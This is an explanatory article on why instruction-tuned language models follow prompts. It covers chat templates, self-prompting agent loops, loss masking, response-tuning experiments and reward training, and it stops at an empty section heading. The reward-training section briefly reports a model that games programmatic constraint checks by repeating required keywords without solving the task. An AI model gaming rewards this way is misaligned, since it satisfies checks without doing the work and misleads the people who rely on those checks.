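# Why instruction-tuned language models follow the prompt, and what happens when they are prompted by their own output

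## How a conversation becomes one text for the model to continue

An instruction-tuned language model is one trained to treat part of its input as a request and answer it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, in which the model works through a task over many steps, issuing commands and reading the results. In a chat, a person supplies each new request. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one request, and by then much of the model's input is text that it wrote or that its commands produced. In both cases, the model receives a sequence of text and continues it.

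### One token at a time

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes tokens as integers that index into a fixed list, the vocabulary. Software converts the prompt into these integers before the model runs and converts the output back into text as the model produces it, so a reply appears on the screen piece by piece.

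At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then picks one, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most probable, which is called greedy decoding. It adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the sequence reaches its length limit.

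Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, define a language model accordingly, as a probability distribution over strings of tokens. If x is the prompt and y is the response, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then the probability of the whole response is

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the bar means "given" and the sign ∏ stands for multiplying the terms for all the positions t. Suppose that a response has three tokens, and that the model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 once the first is in place, and the third 0.9 once both are. The response as a whole then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.36. Had the draw for the first place gone to a different token, the other two probabilities would have come out differently as well, because the model would have computed them from a different text.

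The equation is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution over sequences, so it requires no assumptions about how the model works inside. The prompt and the response so far appear to the right of the bar as one sequence of tokens. The model therefore takes its own output as input from the second token of any reply onward, even when it isn't part of an agent.

### Two ways to continue a request for tiramisu

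Whether the response answers the prompt depends on the probabilities, which come from training, and not on the equation itself. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, a base model prompted with "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". This is a reasonable continuation, because people do write lists of similar requests.

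An instruction-tuned model that receives the same words is far more likely to continue with something like "Tiramisu is made by", followed by a method. The RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives a similar example. Asked for the capital of France, a base model might add questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while the tuned model replies that it is Paris. The tuned model still predicts tokens. According to Aalto University's *Instruction tuning and RLHF*, training changes which continuations it favours. Developers usually begin that training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Saying that the model followed the instruction therefore means that training has made the tokens of an answer probable after text of this sort.

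### What the chat template does

The chat template is a fixed format, in practice a short piece of code that comes with the model, for joining a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. Each message has a role. The system role is for the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. The user role is for the person's messages, the assistant role for the model's replies, and a tool role for the results of commands. Because a bare sequence of tokens doesn't identify the speakers, the template turns each role into a role tag, a marker that separates one speaker's text from another's.

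Formats differ even between models tuned from the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, compares two models tuned from Mistral-7B. One uses markers around the user's messages only, so the assistant's text is whatever follows them. The other puts a tag naming the speaker before every message. Hugging Face warns that a model performs drastically worse when it receives the wrong markers.

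Suppose the system prompt is "Answer briefly". The user writes "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", the model replies "Layer soaked biscuits with mascarpone cream and chill", and the user then asks "Can I leave out the coffee?" The model now receives all four messages in order as one unbroken sequence. Each message is preceded by a marker that opens a system, user or assistant turn and followed by a marker that closes it. The sequence ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

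The calling program has the template add that last marker to cue a reply. Without it, according to Hugging Face, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The program therefore writes the change of speaker into the text. The model ends its reply by producing the marker that closes the turn, and the program stops requesting tokens when that marker appears.

In the sequence above, the model's first reply, the recipe, has become input. It was y when the model wrote it and is now part of x, where only the markers around it distinguish it from the user's words. The RLHF Book includes a conversation in which the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant turn contains the answer "Oh just 6", and the user asks whether the assistant is sure. The model's next reply has to continue a text in which an assistant has already given that answer.

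The model itself is the same for both replies, because its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a conversation. The conversation holds together because somebody sends the earlier text again. *Using the Messages API* describes Anthropic's interface for developers as stateless by default, so the caller sends the full history with each request. An option in beta lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation for a short while so that the caller doesn't have to resend it. Codex also resends the history. Bolin explains that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse the computation it has already done on that part. This saves time and money without changing the model's input.

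The caller can therefore write the model's earlier messages. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from its model, Claude, and that they may write such messages themselves. An assistant tag shows where the caller put a text, but the model may not have written it. Developers have long used this for prefilling, where the caller puts an unfinished assistant message last and the model continues it. In Anthropic's example, the message stops at an open bracket, just before the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and the model supplies the letter. Anthropic's newer models don't accept prefills, though they still accept finished assistant messages earlier in the history. Anthropic places tighter limits on changes to the thinking that a model writes before its visible answer. This thinking comes with a cryptographic signature, and, according to Anthropic's *Context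 windows*, the interface returns an error if a caller has modified it.

All of this has to fit into the context window, which is all the text available to the model when it predicts the next token, including the reply so far. Most of Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens, of which a single reply can take up to 128,000. The system prompt, messages, tool descriptions, tool results, and thinking all count toward the total, although some older models drop the thinking from earlier turns. Text that is no longer in the window can affect the next token only if some trace of it, such as a summary, is still there.

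### When no person writes the next message

In an agent, the caller is a harness, an ordinary program that calls the model, runs its tools and determines the model's next input. The Codex harness, as Bolin describes it, assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead.

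Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write the same loop as a growing history. Let I be the system prompt together with the task, aₜ the model's response at step t, and oₜ what the environment returns, such as the output of a command. Before step t the model has in front of it

hₜ = (I, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

and the harness draws aₜ from the model's distribution given hₜ. The history hₜ has taken the place of the prompt x in the earlier equation. A person had a hand in I, which keeps its length. Everything that grows is either the model's own output or a response to it.

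In a self-prompting loop, the model's output returns as part of its next input with no new human message. The harness builds a sequence from its stored messages and ends it with the cue for an assistant turn. The model continues the sequence. The harness then stores the output, carries out any tool call in it, and chooses the format and role tag for the output, or its result, in the next sequence. Most harnesses stop when the model addresses the user. In the harness from *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), a finished response starts the next cycle, and the system prompt describes that response as a private note from the model to itself.

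The tag matters because roles have different priority. In OpenAI's interface, Bolin reports, system ranks highest, followed by developer (the role for instructions from whoever built the application), user and assistant, so a model's own earlier words rank lowest when they are tagged as assistant. The same words can get a different tag depending on how they return to the conversation. Text with the user tag may not come from a user at all. Codex, for example, puts a description of the working directory and the command shell under that tag.

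Most often, the harness adds the model's output to the transcript as an assistant turn and keeps it there for all later calls. Codex does this with the model's messages, and it also keeps tool requests and their results in the history. Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and the template in the RLHF Book raises an error if they don't alternate, so something normally has to separate consecutive assistant messages. In an agent with tools, that is a tool result. In a loop without tools, the harness can insert a filler user turn such as "Continue", and the model then receives what looks like a request from a person, although no person made one.

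A model's output can also return to it as a summary. When a run outgrows the context window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, usually written by the model itself. Systems differ in how they tag this summary. Jiang and colleagues keep the original task prompt and add the summary in a new user message, with an introduction that credits it to "another agent". When Anthropic's interface compacts a conversation automatically, the summary is part of the model's response, which Anthropic's sample code appends under the assistant tag. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers who run their own summariser instead send the summary as a message of their own. The system's design therefore determines whether the same summary comes back as something the assistant wrote or something a user sent.

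A model may write a note or a file with one tool call and read it with another, perhaps much later. The words it wrote in an assistant turn then return under the tool tag, as the result of a command. When Codex prints a project's README file, the contents arrive as tool output whether a person or an agent wrote them. Szeider's agents write, list, search and read their memories in this way, and the memories last from one cycle to the next. A harness can also load text without waiting for a tool call. Codex gathers standing "user instructions" from several sources and inserts them under the user tag before the conversation begins. If one of those sources is a file the agent can edit, a sentence it wrote last week may return this week as an instruction from the user.

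The remaining route leads to another instance, a second running copy of a model with its own context window. The harness keeps a separate list of messages for each instance. When instance A finishes a reply, the harness stores it under the assistant tag in A's list and, in the simplest arrangement, under the user tag in B's, because B's template needs a user turn for B to answer. The harness stores B's reply the same way with the tags reversed, so each instance is the assistant in its own list and the other is the user. A harness can also deliver messages through a tool. Szeider's agents write to a human operator with a messaging tool and get the operator's answer as the tool's return value. A harness could connect two agents in the same way, and the messages they receive would then carry the tool tag. With the user tag, B's sequence contains no sign that a model wrote the message, unless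 the harness adds a line to that effect or the message's content reveals it.

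## How training on example answers ties the response to the prompt

For supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write the example responses in advance. A training program then runs the base model on one prompt and its response, measures how improbable the response was given that prompt, and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. The program repeats this for the whole set of examples, often several times.

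### The loss and the tokens it leaves out

The measure of improbability is the loss. For k examples, where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prompt of example i and y⁽ⁱ⁾ its response, Hewitt and colleagues define it as

L = −(1/k) Σᵢ log p(y⁽ⁱ⁾ | x⁽ⁱ⁾)

The sign Σ means that the terms of all k examples are added, so L is the average of −log p over the set. Since p(y | x) is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The three tokens of the response in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so they add 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 to the response's loss, for a total of 1.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A response that the model was certain to produce would have a loss of zero.

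At every position, the program supplies the example's own tokens up to that point and looks up the probability that the model gives to the example's next token. This is called teacher forcing, and the model doesn't write anything during it. The model is therefore trained on responses that somebody else has begun well, but in use it has to continue its own text.

The program could count the prompt's tokens as well. By the chain rule, the loss on the whole sequence would then be

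−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

where −log p(x) measures how badly the model predicts the request and −log p(y | x) how badly it predicts the answer. In a chat, the model never has to write the request, because a person supplies it. Most training programs therefore drop −log p(x). An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, write this as a switch on every token: the program multiplies the token's loss by 1 if it belongs to the response and by 0 if it doesn't. Engineers call this loss masking. A masked token still belongs to the model's input and can change the probability of every response token after it. The model just gets no training in producing it.

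### How much the prompt lowers the loss

Suppose a training set has 1,030 equally common prompts, each with a different answer, and the model has memorized all the answers. This is the size of LIMA, a collection of examples used in several of the experiments below. If the model's output doesn't depend on the prompt, its average loss is lowest when it gives every answer a probability of 1/1,030, since raising one probability would lower others and increase the average loss. The loss is then ln 1,030, or about 6.9 nats per response. If the output does depend on the prompt, the model can give the right answer a probability close to 1, and the loss falls almost to zero.

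Nearly all of those 6.9 nats come from the start of the response. Once a response has opened with "Tiramisu is made by", those words identify the answer, and the model could finish it without the prompt. Averaged over a response of 500 tokens, using the prompt reduces the loss by only about 0.014 nats per token. But this reduction occurs in every example, so training moves the weights toward using the prompt.

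But a low loss on these examples doesn't guarantee that the model will answer other prompts. A model could bring the loss to zero by memorizing the 1,030 prompts and their answers, which wouldn't help it answer a new prompt. Models tuned on LIMA do answer new prompts, so either the model learns something much more general from the 1,030 pairs, or it could already match answers to requests before tuning.

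### Training on answers alone

To separate these possibilities, Hewitt and colleagues replaced each of LIMA's prompts with an empty string, kept the role tags, and trained on the responses. They call this response tuning. It fits only p(y), whereas ordinary tuning fits p(y | x). In the worked example, no model trained this way could avoid the 6.9 nats of loss, because the input no longer shows which answer is correct. Hewitt expected the resulting model to produce nonsense, and ran the experiment only to make sure.

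The experiments used two base models with about seven billion weights each, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, and repeated each training run five times. The evaluation used AlpacaEval, a collection of varied requests for which another language model picks the better of two answers, with a correction for length. Each model was compared with the same base model tuned on LIMA in the ordinary way, prompts included, so equal quality would mean winning 50% of the comparisons. Llama-2-7B won 2.4% before any tuning and 43.3% after response tuning. For OLMo the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%.

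Hewitt and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The role tags contain the words "user" and "assistant", which might have hinted at a conversation, but the response-tuned Llama still had a win rate of 41.8% when they replaced them with the letters A and B. Some responses begin by restating the question, which might have given away the prompt. The researchers used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 such responses among the 1,030, and OLMo's win rate stayed at 43.3%, though it varied more from run to run.

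If response tuning can't teach the model which response belongs to which instruction, the base model must already have much of that information. Hewitt and colleagues tested this on random pairs of examples from another training set, Alpaca. They measured how often a model, given one example's instruction, assigned a higher probability to that example's response than to the other's. A model that didn't use the instruction would do so half the time. The base Llama-2-7B did so for 80.4% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, tuning didn't make either model better at matching responses to instructions.

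A base model can rank answers correctly and still not give one, because a continuation that isn't an answer may be more probable than all of them. In an invented example, a base model is given a request for a tiramisu recipe and assigns a probability of 0.90 to a further request, 0.08 to a tiramisu recipe and 0.02 to an explanation of photosynthesis. Response tuning makes answers in general more probable. If it multiplies the weight of both answers by 50 and doesn't change the weight of the further request, the weights become 0.90 for the further request, 4 for the recipe and 1 for the explanation. Dividing by their total gives probabilities of about 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17. The recipe is now the most likely continuation, even though the training treated both answers the same way. Hewitt and colleagues propose this explanation.

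An and colleagues independently ran much the same experiment with newer base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and two sizes of Gemma 2) and responses from three datasets of 1,000 to 52,000 examples. Human raters found 94% to 99% of the untuned models' answers unacceptable. The share was 2% to 18% for response-tuned models, depending on the model and dataset, and 1% to 14% for instruction-tuned models. The raters declared a tie in most direct comparisons between the two kinds of tuned model, but otherwise they usually preferred the instruction-tuned one. In those cases, An and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned model had often chosen a format better suited to the request. Part of what a model learns from seeing prompts and responses together, then, is which kind of answer a request calls for.

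Their test of refusals is harder to dismiss. They added up to 500 refusals to the training responses, each explaining why the assistant was declining, but left out the harmful requests. The models then refused harmful requests at rates approaching those of models trained on both requests and responses, though they needed more examples. They were not noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests with similar wording. Training had only made refusals more likely overall, yet the models produced them after the requests they suited. Because each refusal explained its reason, it also described the kind of request it answered, which may be how the models matched the two.

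An and colleagues also got the effect without changing any weights. When they put a few sample responses without their requests into a base model's prompt, the model answered new requests about as well as it did with the requests included.

### Poems, chess games and three rules

The model may only need to learn what good answers look like. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by tuning the two base models on one kind of task at a time, such as writing a poem to a given title or solving a school mathematics problem, so that the example answers looked wrong for most requests. They then gave the tuned models the general requests from AlpacaEval. The table shows how often each version won against the same base model with ordinary instruction tuning.

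| Training examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems answered a question about the names of US states with an ordinary paragraph. The models kept small features of their training answers, such as the four hash signs and whole number that end the mathematics solutions, but they followed the training format closely only when a request resembled the training prompts. The exception was the model tuned on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to how predictable opening moves are.

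These win rates are well below those of response tuning, so examples of good general answers do help. But even narrow examples move a base model partway toward answering whatever it receives. Hewitt and colleagues therefore warn that developers who tune a model for one task should test it as they would a general chatbot, because it may behave like one on other inputs.

They then asked how simple a change could have this effect, and wrote one by hand. They left the base model as it was and multiplied its probabilities by those of a small program:

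p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a candidate for the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The program gives each token a score, and adding s to a token's score multiplies its weight by eˢ. It has three rules:

- The end token's score rises steadily with the length of the response and would reach 15 at 250 tokens, because base models tend to go on far too long.
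- Fifteen tokens get a fixed change. The word "I" loses 5 points, which cuts its weight to about 1/150, because base models often use it to open a needless refusal. The angle bracket from the role tags loses 4, since the models tend to repeat the tags, while some formatting marks gain 1.
- Any token that has already appeared loses 1.5 points, which discourages the model from writing variations on its first sentence.

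With these rules, the base Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. It won 10.4% without the rule for the end token, 14.3% without the penalty on repeated words, and 16.3% without the fixed changes. The rules contain no information about which answer suits which request, so that information has to come from the base model. Hewitt answers "Probably not" to the question of whether tuned models learn these particular rules. The experiment shows only that a simple change can be enough, and a win rate of 24.4% is still far below 50%.

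### Does tuning teach instruction-following or reveal it?

Pretraining seems to supply much of the mapping from requests to answers. Tuning does push a model to use the prompt, because using it lowers the loss, as in the worked example. But most of the behaviour remained when these experiments removed that pressure. An and colleagues point to the question-and-answer threads of Stack Exchange, a common source of pretraining text, where a reply is easier to predict for a model that uses the question. Using the question therefore lowers the loss in pretraining too, over far more text than 1,030 examples. Tuning then makes an answer the likely kind of continuation.

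This evidence is limited. The direct tests used models with at most nine billion weights. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, the model used for comparison had been trained on only 1,030 examples, so it was easier to nearly match than a commercial assistant would be. AlpacaEval consists of single requests, so a high score doesn't show that a model will keep to a detailed list of conditions. In 2025, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, by Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, still described the finding as needing further validation.

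Another problem is that many developers now mix instructions and responses into pretraining, and a base model that has already had such training would need little more. Nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama 2. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally add instruction data, and An and colleagues repeated their main test on an OLMo model for the same reason. The effect held both times. Success with response tuning on a base model released in 2026 would be weaker evidence of what models learn from ordinary text, since the model may well have seen conversations in pretraining.

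Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested larger models indirectly in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models of up to 72 billion weights on about 123,000 examples after damaging the instructions, for instance by deleting, replacing or shuffling a quarter of the words. This did little harm to performance. The 70-billion-weight Llama scored 78.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after tuning on intact instructions, and 78.6% after tuning on instructions that were all damaged. When they shuffled every word of every instruction in a smaller test, the 8-billion-weight Llama's score rose from 60.9% to 62.3% on a set of reasoning tasks and from 56% to 58% on school mathematics.

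This evidence is weaker than it looks because Alajrami and colleagues damaged only the instruction. They left the accompanying material intact, such as the paragraph to be shortened, so the model could often infer the task from it. An untuned model also does well on their benchmarks. The smaller Qwen, for example, scored 74.3% on MMLU both before and after tuning. The results show that tuning doesn't depend on well-formed instructions, but not how well these models would follow an unusual request.

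The broader argument goes back to 2023, when the researchers who assembled LIMA proposed what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. Critics reply that if the capability were already there, a little tuning should bring all of it out, and on many tasks performance keeps rising with a great deal more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides have been using "knowledge" and "capabilities" without defining them, and they propose something to measure instead:

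C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it has access to the weights θ

Such a program might contain a prompt, a small set of extra weights, or compressed examples for tuning the model. Its length in bits measures how much information it adds to the model to reach the desired performance. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Hewitt's three rules are one such program, which is very short, at about twenty lines of Python, and gets a modest score.

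Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the measure to mathematics, translation and instruction-following, using three open models of 3 to 32 billion weights. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image file, were enough to adapt a model to strong performance. They also compared two of the models at different stages of training. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but reaching it in full took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, the same performance took programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

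Pretraining makes the performance possible, as the hypothesis holds, but the critics are right that a short prompt or a handful of examples doesn't get all of it out of a base model. Whatever post-training adds to the weights is information that a user would otherwise have to supply. Whether post-training "teaches" or "reveals" therefore depends on the level of performance required. A reasonable answer to an ordinary request needs very little beyond pretraining, but the best performance these models can reach needs a good deal more.

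Two papers add that tuning changes more than the format of a reply. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compares base models, tuned models and people on repeated material, and reports that tuning alters how models process the repeated items themselves. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) examines prompts in which somebody expresses a belief that contradicts the model's training. Base models went along with such prompts about as often as their tuned versions, or more often, except for Qwen3-8B. Tuning makes a model more likely to answer a request, but generally not more likely to accept claims in the prompt.

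### Training a model to write prompts

Loss masking does not train the model to write prompts. This hardly matters in a chat, but in a self-prompting loop the model has to write prompts as well as responses. Chatterjee and colleagues tested the effect of including prompt tokens in the loss. They gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1, where the usual masked loss gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 and response tokens a weight of 1. They tuned 525 models, using five base models, three datasets and 35 combinations of weights.

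In tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, the usual setting never gave the best average over the five benchmarks. The best setting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms, with gains ranging from under 1% to about 20%. These gains overstate what a developer could expect, because the researchers picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the gains. Giving full weight to both prompt and response tokens was best in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset.

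It isn't clear when prompt loss helps. Earlier studies summarised by Chatterjee and colleagues found a benefit mainly when responses were short or there were few examples. Their own analysis instead suggests giving prompt loss more weight when responses are long relative to prompts, but a correlation across three datasets is weak evidence.

They also tried the opposite of response tuning and put all the loss on the prompts. In many cases, a model trained only to predict requests followed them better than the base model did. With the largest dataset, it improved on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the two smaller datasets, the gains were mostly on a test that uses a program to check explicit conditions, such as a length limit. Training on either the prompts or the responses can therefore bring a base model closer to answering requests, which again suggests that the base model already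 had much of the connection between the two.

The masked loss also affects prompts indirectly. Chatterjee and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions and found that ordinary tuning had made the training prompts less probable, even though the loss excludes them. The average probability of response tokens hardly changed in two of the three. This is compatible with Hewitt and colleagues' explanation, because a large change in the probability of the first few tokens, which determine whether the model begins an answer, may barely affect the average over a long response.

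Developers often test assistants with a second model in the role of the user, so *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) examined how well tuned models write prompts. The researchers trained a model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real conversations with the mask reversed, so that the loss counted the user's messages and left out the assistant's. The model learned to write each user message from the conversation so far and a brief statement of what the user wants. It also learned to end the conversation, which assistants in the user's role rarely do.

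Naous and colleagues measured how well each model predicted real users' messages by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. On conversations from a source outside the training data, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4. Llama 3 8B, the base model they trained it from, had 40.9, and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had 36.3. The tuned version was slightly better than the base model at predicting users, and in their other comparisons the gap was often larger. This seems to conflict with Chatterjee and colleagues' finding that tuning makes prompts less probable. But the two results may be compatible, because Naous and colleagues told the assistant models in some detail how to write like a user, and instruction-tuned models respond to such directions.

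Assistants write prompts that are recognisably different from people's. Naous and colleagues compared opening messages from real users and from different models, measuring how much of the vocabulary was new from one message to the next. The figure was 94.0% for real users, 94.6% for UserLM-8b and 74.4% for GPT-4o playing a user. GPT-4o's messages were also clearer and more direct than people's, which made them easier to answer. As an assistant, GPT-4o succeeded in 74.6% of coding and mathematics conversations when another copy of itself played the user, but in 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They also found that better assistants were worse at imitating users, and that a base model was a better starting point than an assistant for training a model to do so.

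A base model can write usable instructions, too. *Self-Instruct* (2023), an early and influential method, used the original GPT-3 to write its own training examples. Each prompt listed eight sample instructions, drawn at first from 175 that people had written, and GPT-3 continued the list. This produced more than 52,000 instructions. Of 200 that a reviewer checked, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct. GPT-3 wrote requests more reliably than it answered them because base models are good at continuing text such as a list of requests. Before it was trained on these examples, with the prompt tokens masked, it could barely follow instructions.

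Loss masking depends on a token's position in the conversation, not its purpose, so the loss counts prompts that an agent writes in assistant turns. These include plans, notes for later and directions for another instance, which are prompts in the sense that a model will read them and act on them. If the training examples include such texts, the model learns to write them as it learns to write any other response. If the examples contain only answers to people, supervised fine-tuning never covered this kind of text, and the agent will tend to write its first note to itself in the style it learned for answers.

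## What reward training adds to instruction-following

In reward training, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model generates the responses it is trained on. A person, a second model or a program scores each whole response, and training makes higher-scoring responses more probable.

Suppose a request sets a limit of 50 words. In supervised fine-tuning, the limit affects only a few tokens of the example, mainly the one that ends it, so a model whose output doesn't depend on the limit has only a slightly higher loss. In reward training, a scorer who checks the limit can give a 60-word reply zero reward, however likely each word was. The model also practices continuing text that it has begun badly, which it never does under teacher forcing.

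### From rankings to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 on them with supervised learning. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine responses, most of them written by the tuned model. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse response.

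From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Its loss on a pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response that the contractor ranked higher, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 means that people would choose either response equally often, and a difference of 1 means that they would choose the better one about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of contractors whose rankings had played no part in their training. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

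The last step needed no human labels. The model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the weights to increase

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here E stands for an average, π is the model in training, and π_SFT is a fixed copy of it from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The β term penalizes the model for moving away from that copy, which discourages it from producing odd text that the reward model overrates. The penalty grows as the model gives its responses more probability than the copy does. The last term, in which z is a piece of ordinary pretraining text, limits the loss of other abilities.

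Leaving out that last term, the best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The reward multiplies the probabilities of an existing model, as Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written rules do. It can therefore make a rare response common, but it can't make a response more likely if the starting model never produces it. When β is small, a slight difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability.

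Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses 85% of the time (±3 points) over those of the original GPT-3, which also has 175 billion weights. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included sample exchanges. Even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights beat the largest GPT-3. These figures measure the supervised and reward stages together, but contractors also preferred the final models to versions that had only the supervised stage. Many developers now use a shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

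### Rewards from programs and rubrics

A program can count the sentences in a long answer, which a person comparing two answers may not do. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built a reward from such checks in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They took requests from a public training set and added up to six constraints to each, such as a maximum number of sentences or a list of words to include. The model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and a short function for each constraint tested whether each response met it. Training then raised the probability of the responses that passed more checks than the others.

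The experiment started from Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already had supervised and preference training. Reward training raised the model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, a test whose 25 types of constraint also appeared in that training. Its score also rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which tests 58 types that did not appear. The model had learned something about constraints in general, but it still failed more than half of the unfamiliar ones.

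Pyatkin and colleagues also trained Tülu with DPO on pairs of good and bad responses from other models, selected using the same prompts and checks. The model trained on its own scored responses did much better than the DPO model on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%), which tests the kinds of constraint used in training, but only slightly better on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%), which tests new kinds.

When a program assigns the reward, the model is rewarded only for what the program checks. One training prompt combined a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices with requirements to include certain keywords, write at least 972 words and highlight some passages. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over without solving the problem. In another example from the study, a user wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. Many models write the recipe but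 break the rule, while models trained on these rewards tend to follow the rule and write a worse recipe. After this training, Tülu's win rate on AlpacaEval, the test of general requests used in the earlier experiments, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

The researchers tried to fix this by adding a preference reward. A response that passed the checks earned an extra point if an ordinary reward model also rated it highly, and lost half a point if it didn't. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6%, but IFBench dropped to 30%, less than five points above Tülu's starting score. The combined reward improved general quality but lost most of the progress on unfamiliar constraints.

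No short program can check whether a reply is polite or suits a child. For such requirements, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge the response against it. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a model to check everything else. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trains the judge as well, first on rubric evaluations that people wrote and then by rewarding it for agreeing with them. The assistant also learns to satisfy any quirks that remain in the judge.

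### When the instruction contradicts the task

Models may keep solving a familiar kind of task when the instruction asks for something else. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion weights ordinary test questions, but told them to choose a wrong option, name the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a sum. For the questions that each model had answered correctly under the normal instruction, the researchers counted how often it gave the same answer under the changed one.

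On reading-comprehension questions for middle-school students, the smallest model did so 95.7% of the time and the largest 4.2%. On a set of school science questions, the rate fell from 79.8% to 0.5%. Size didn't always help, though. On one of the arithmetic sets, the largest model solved 97% of the problems but ignored the request to double the answer more often than the model with 9 billion weights.

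In these tests, the models answered without reasoning first. For multiple-choice and sentiment questions, Farajidizaji and Raina took the answer from the probabilities of the first token, and the arithmetic prompts asked for only the final number. They also tested only finished models, so they could not tell which stage of training was responsible. Pretraining and reward training plausibly both contribute, because in pretraining text a question with four options is normally followed by the right letter, and a reward for correct answers strengthens the model's tendency to give that letter.

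### Training on which instruction has priority

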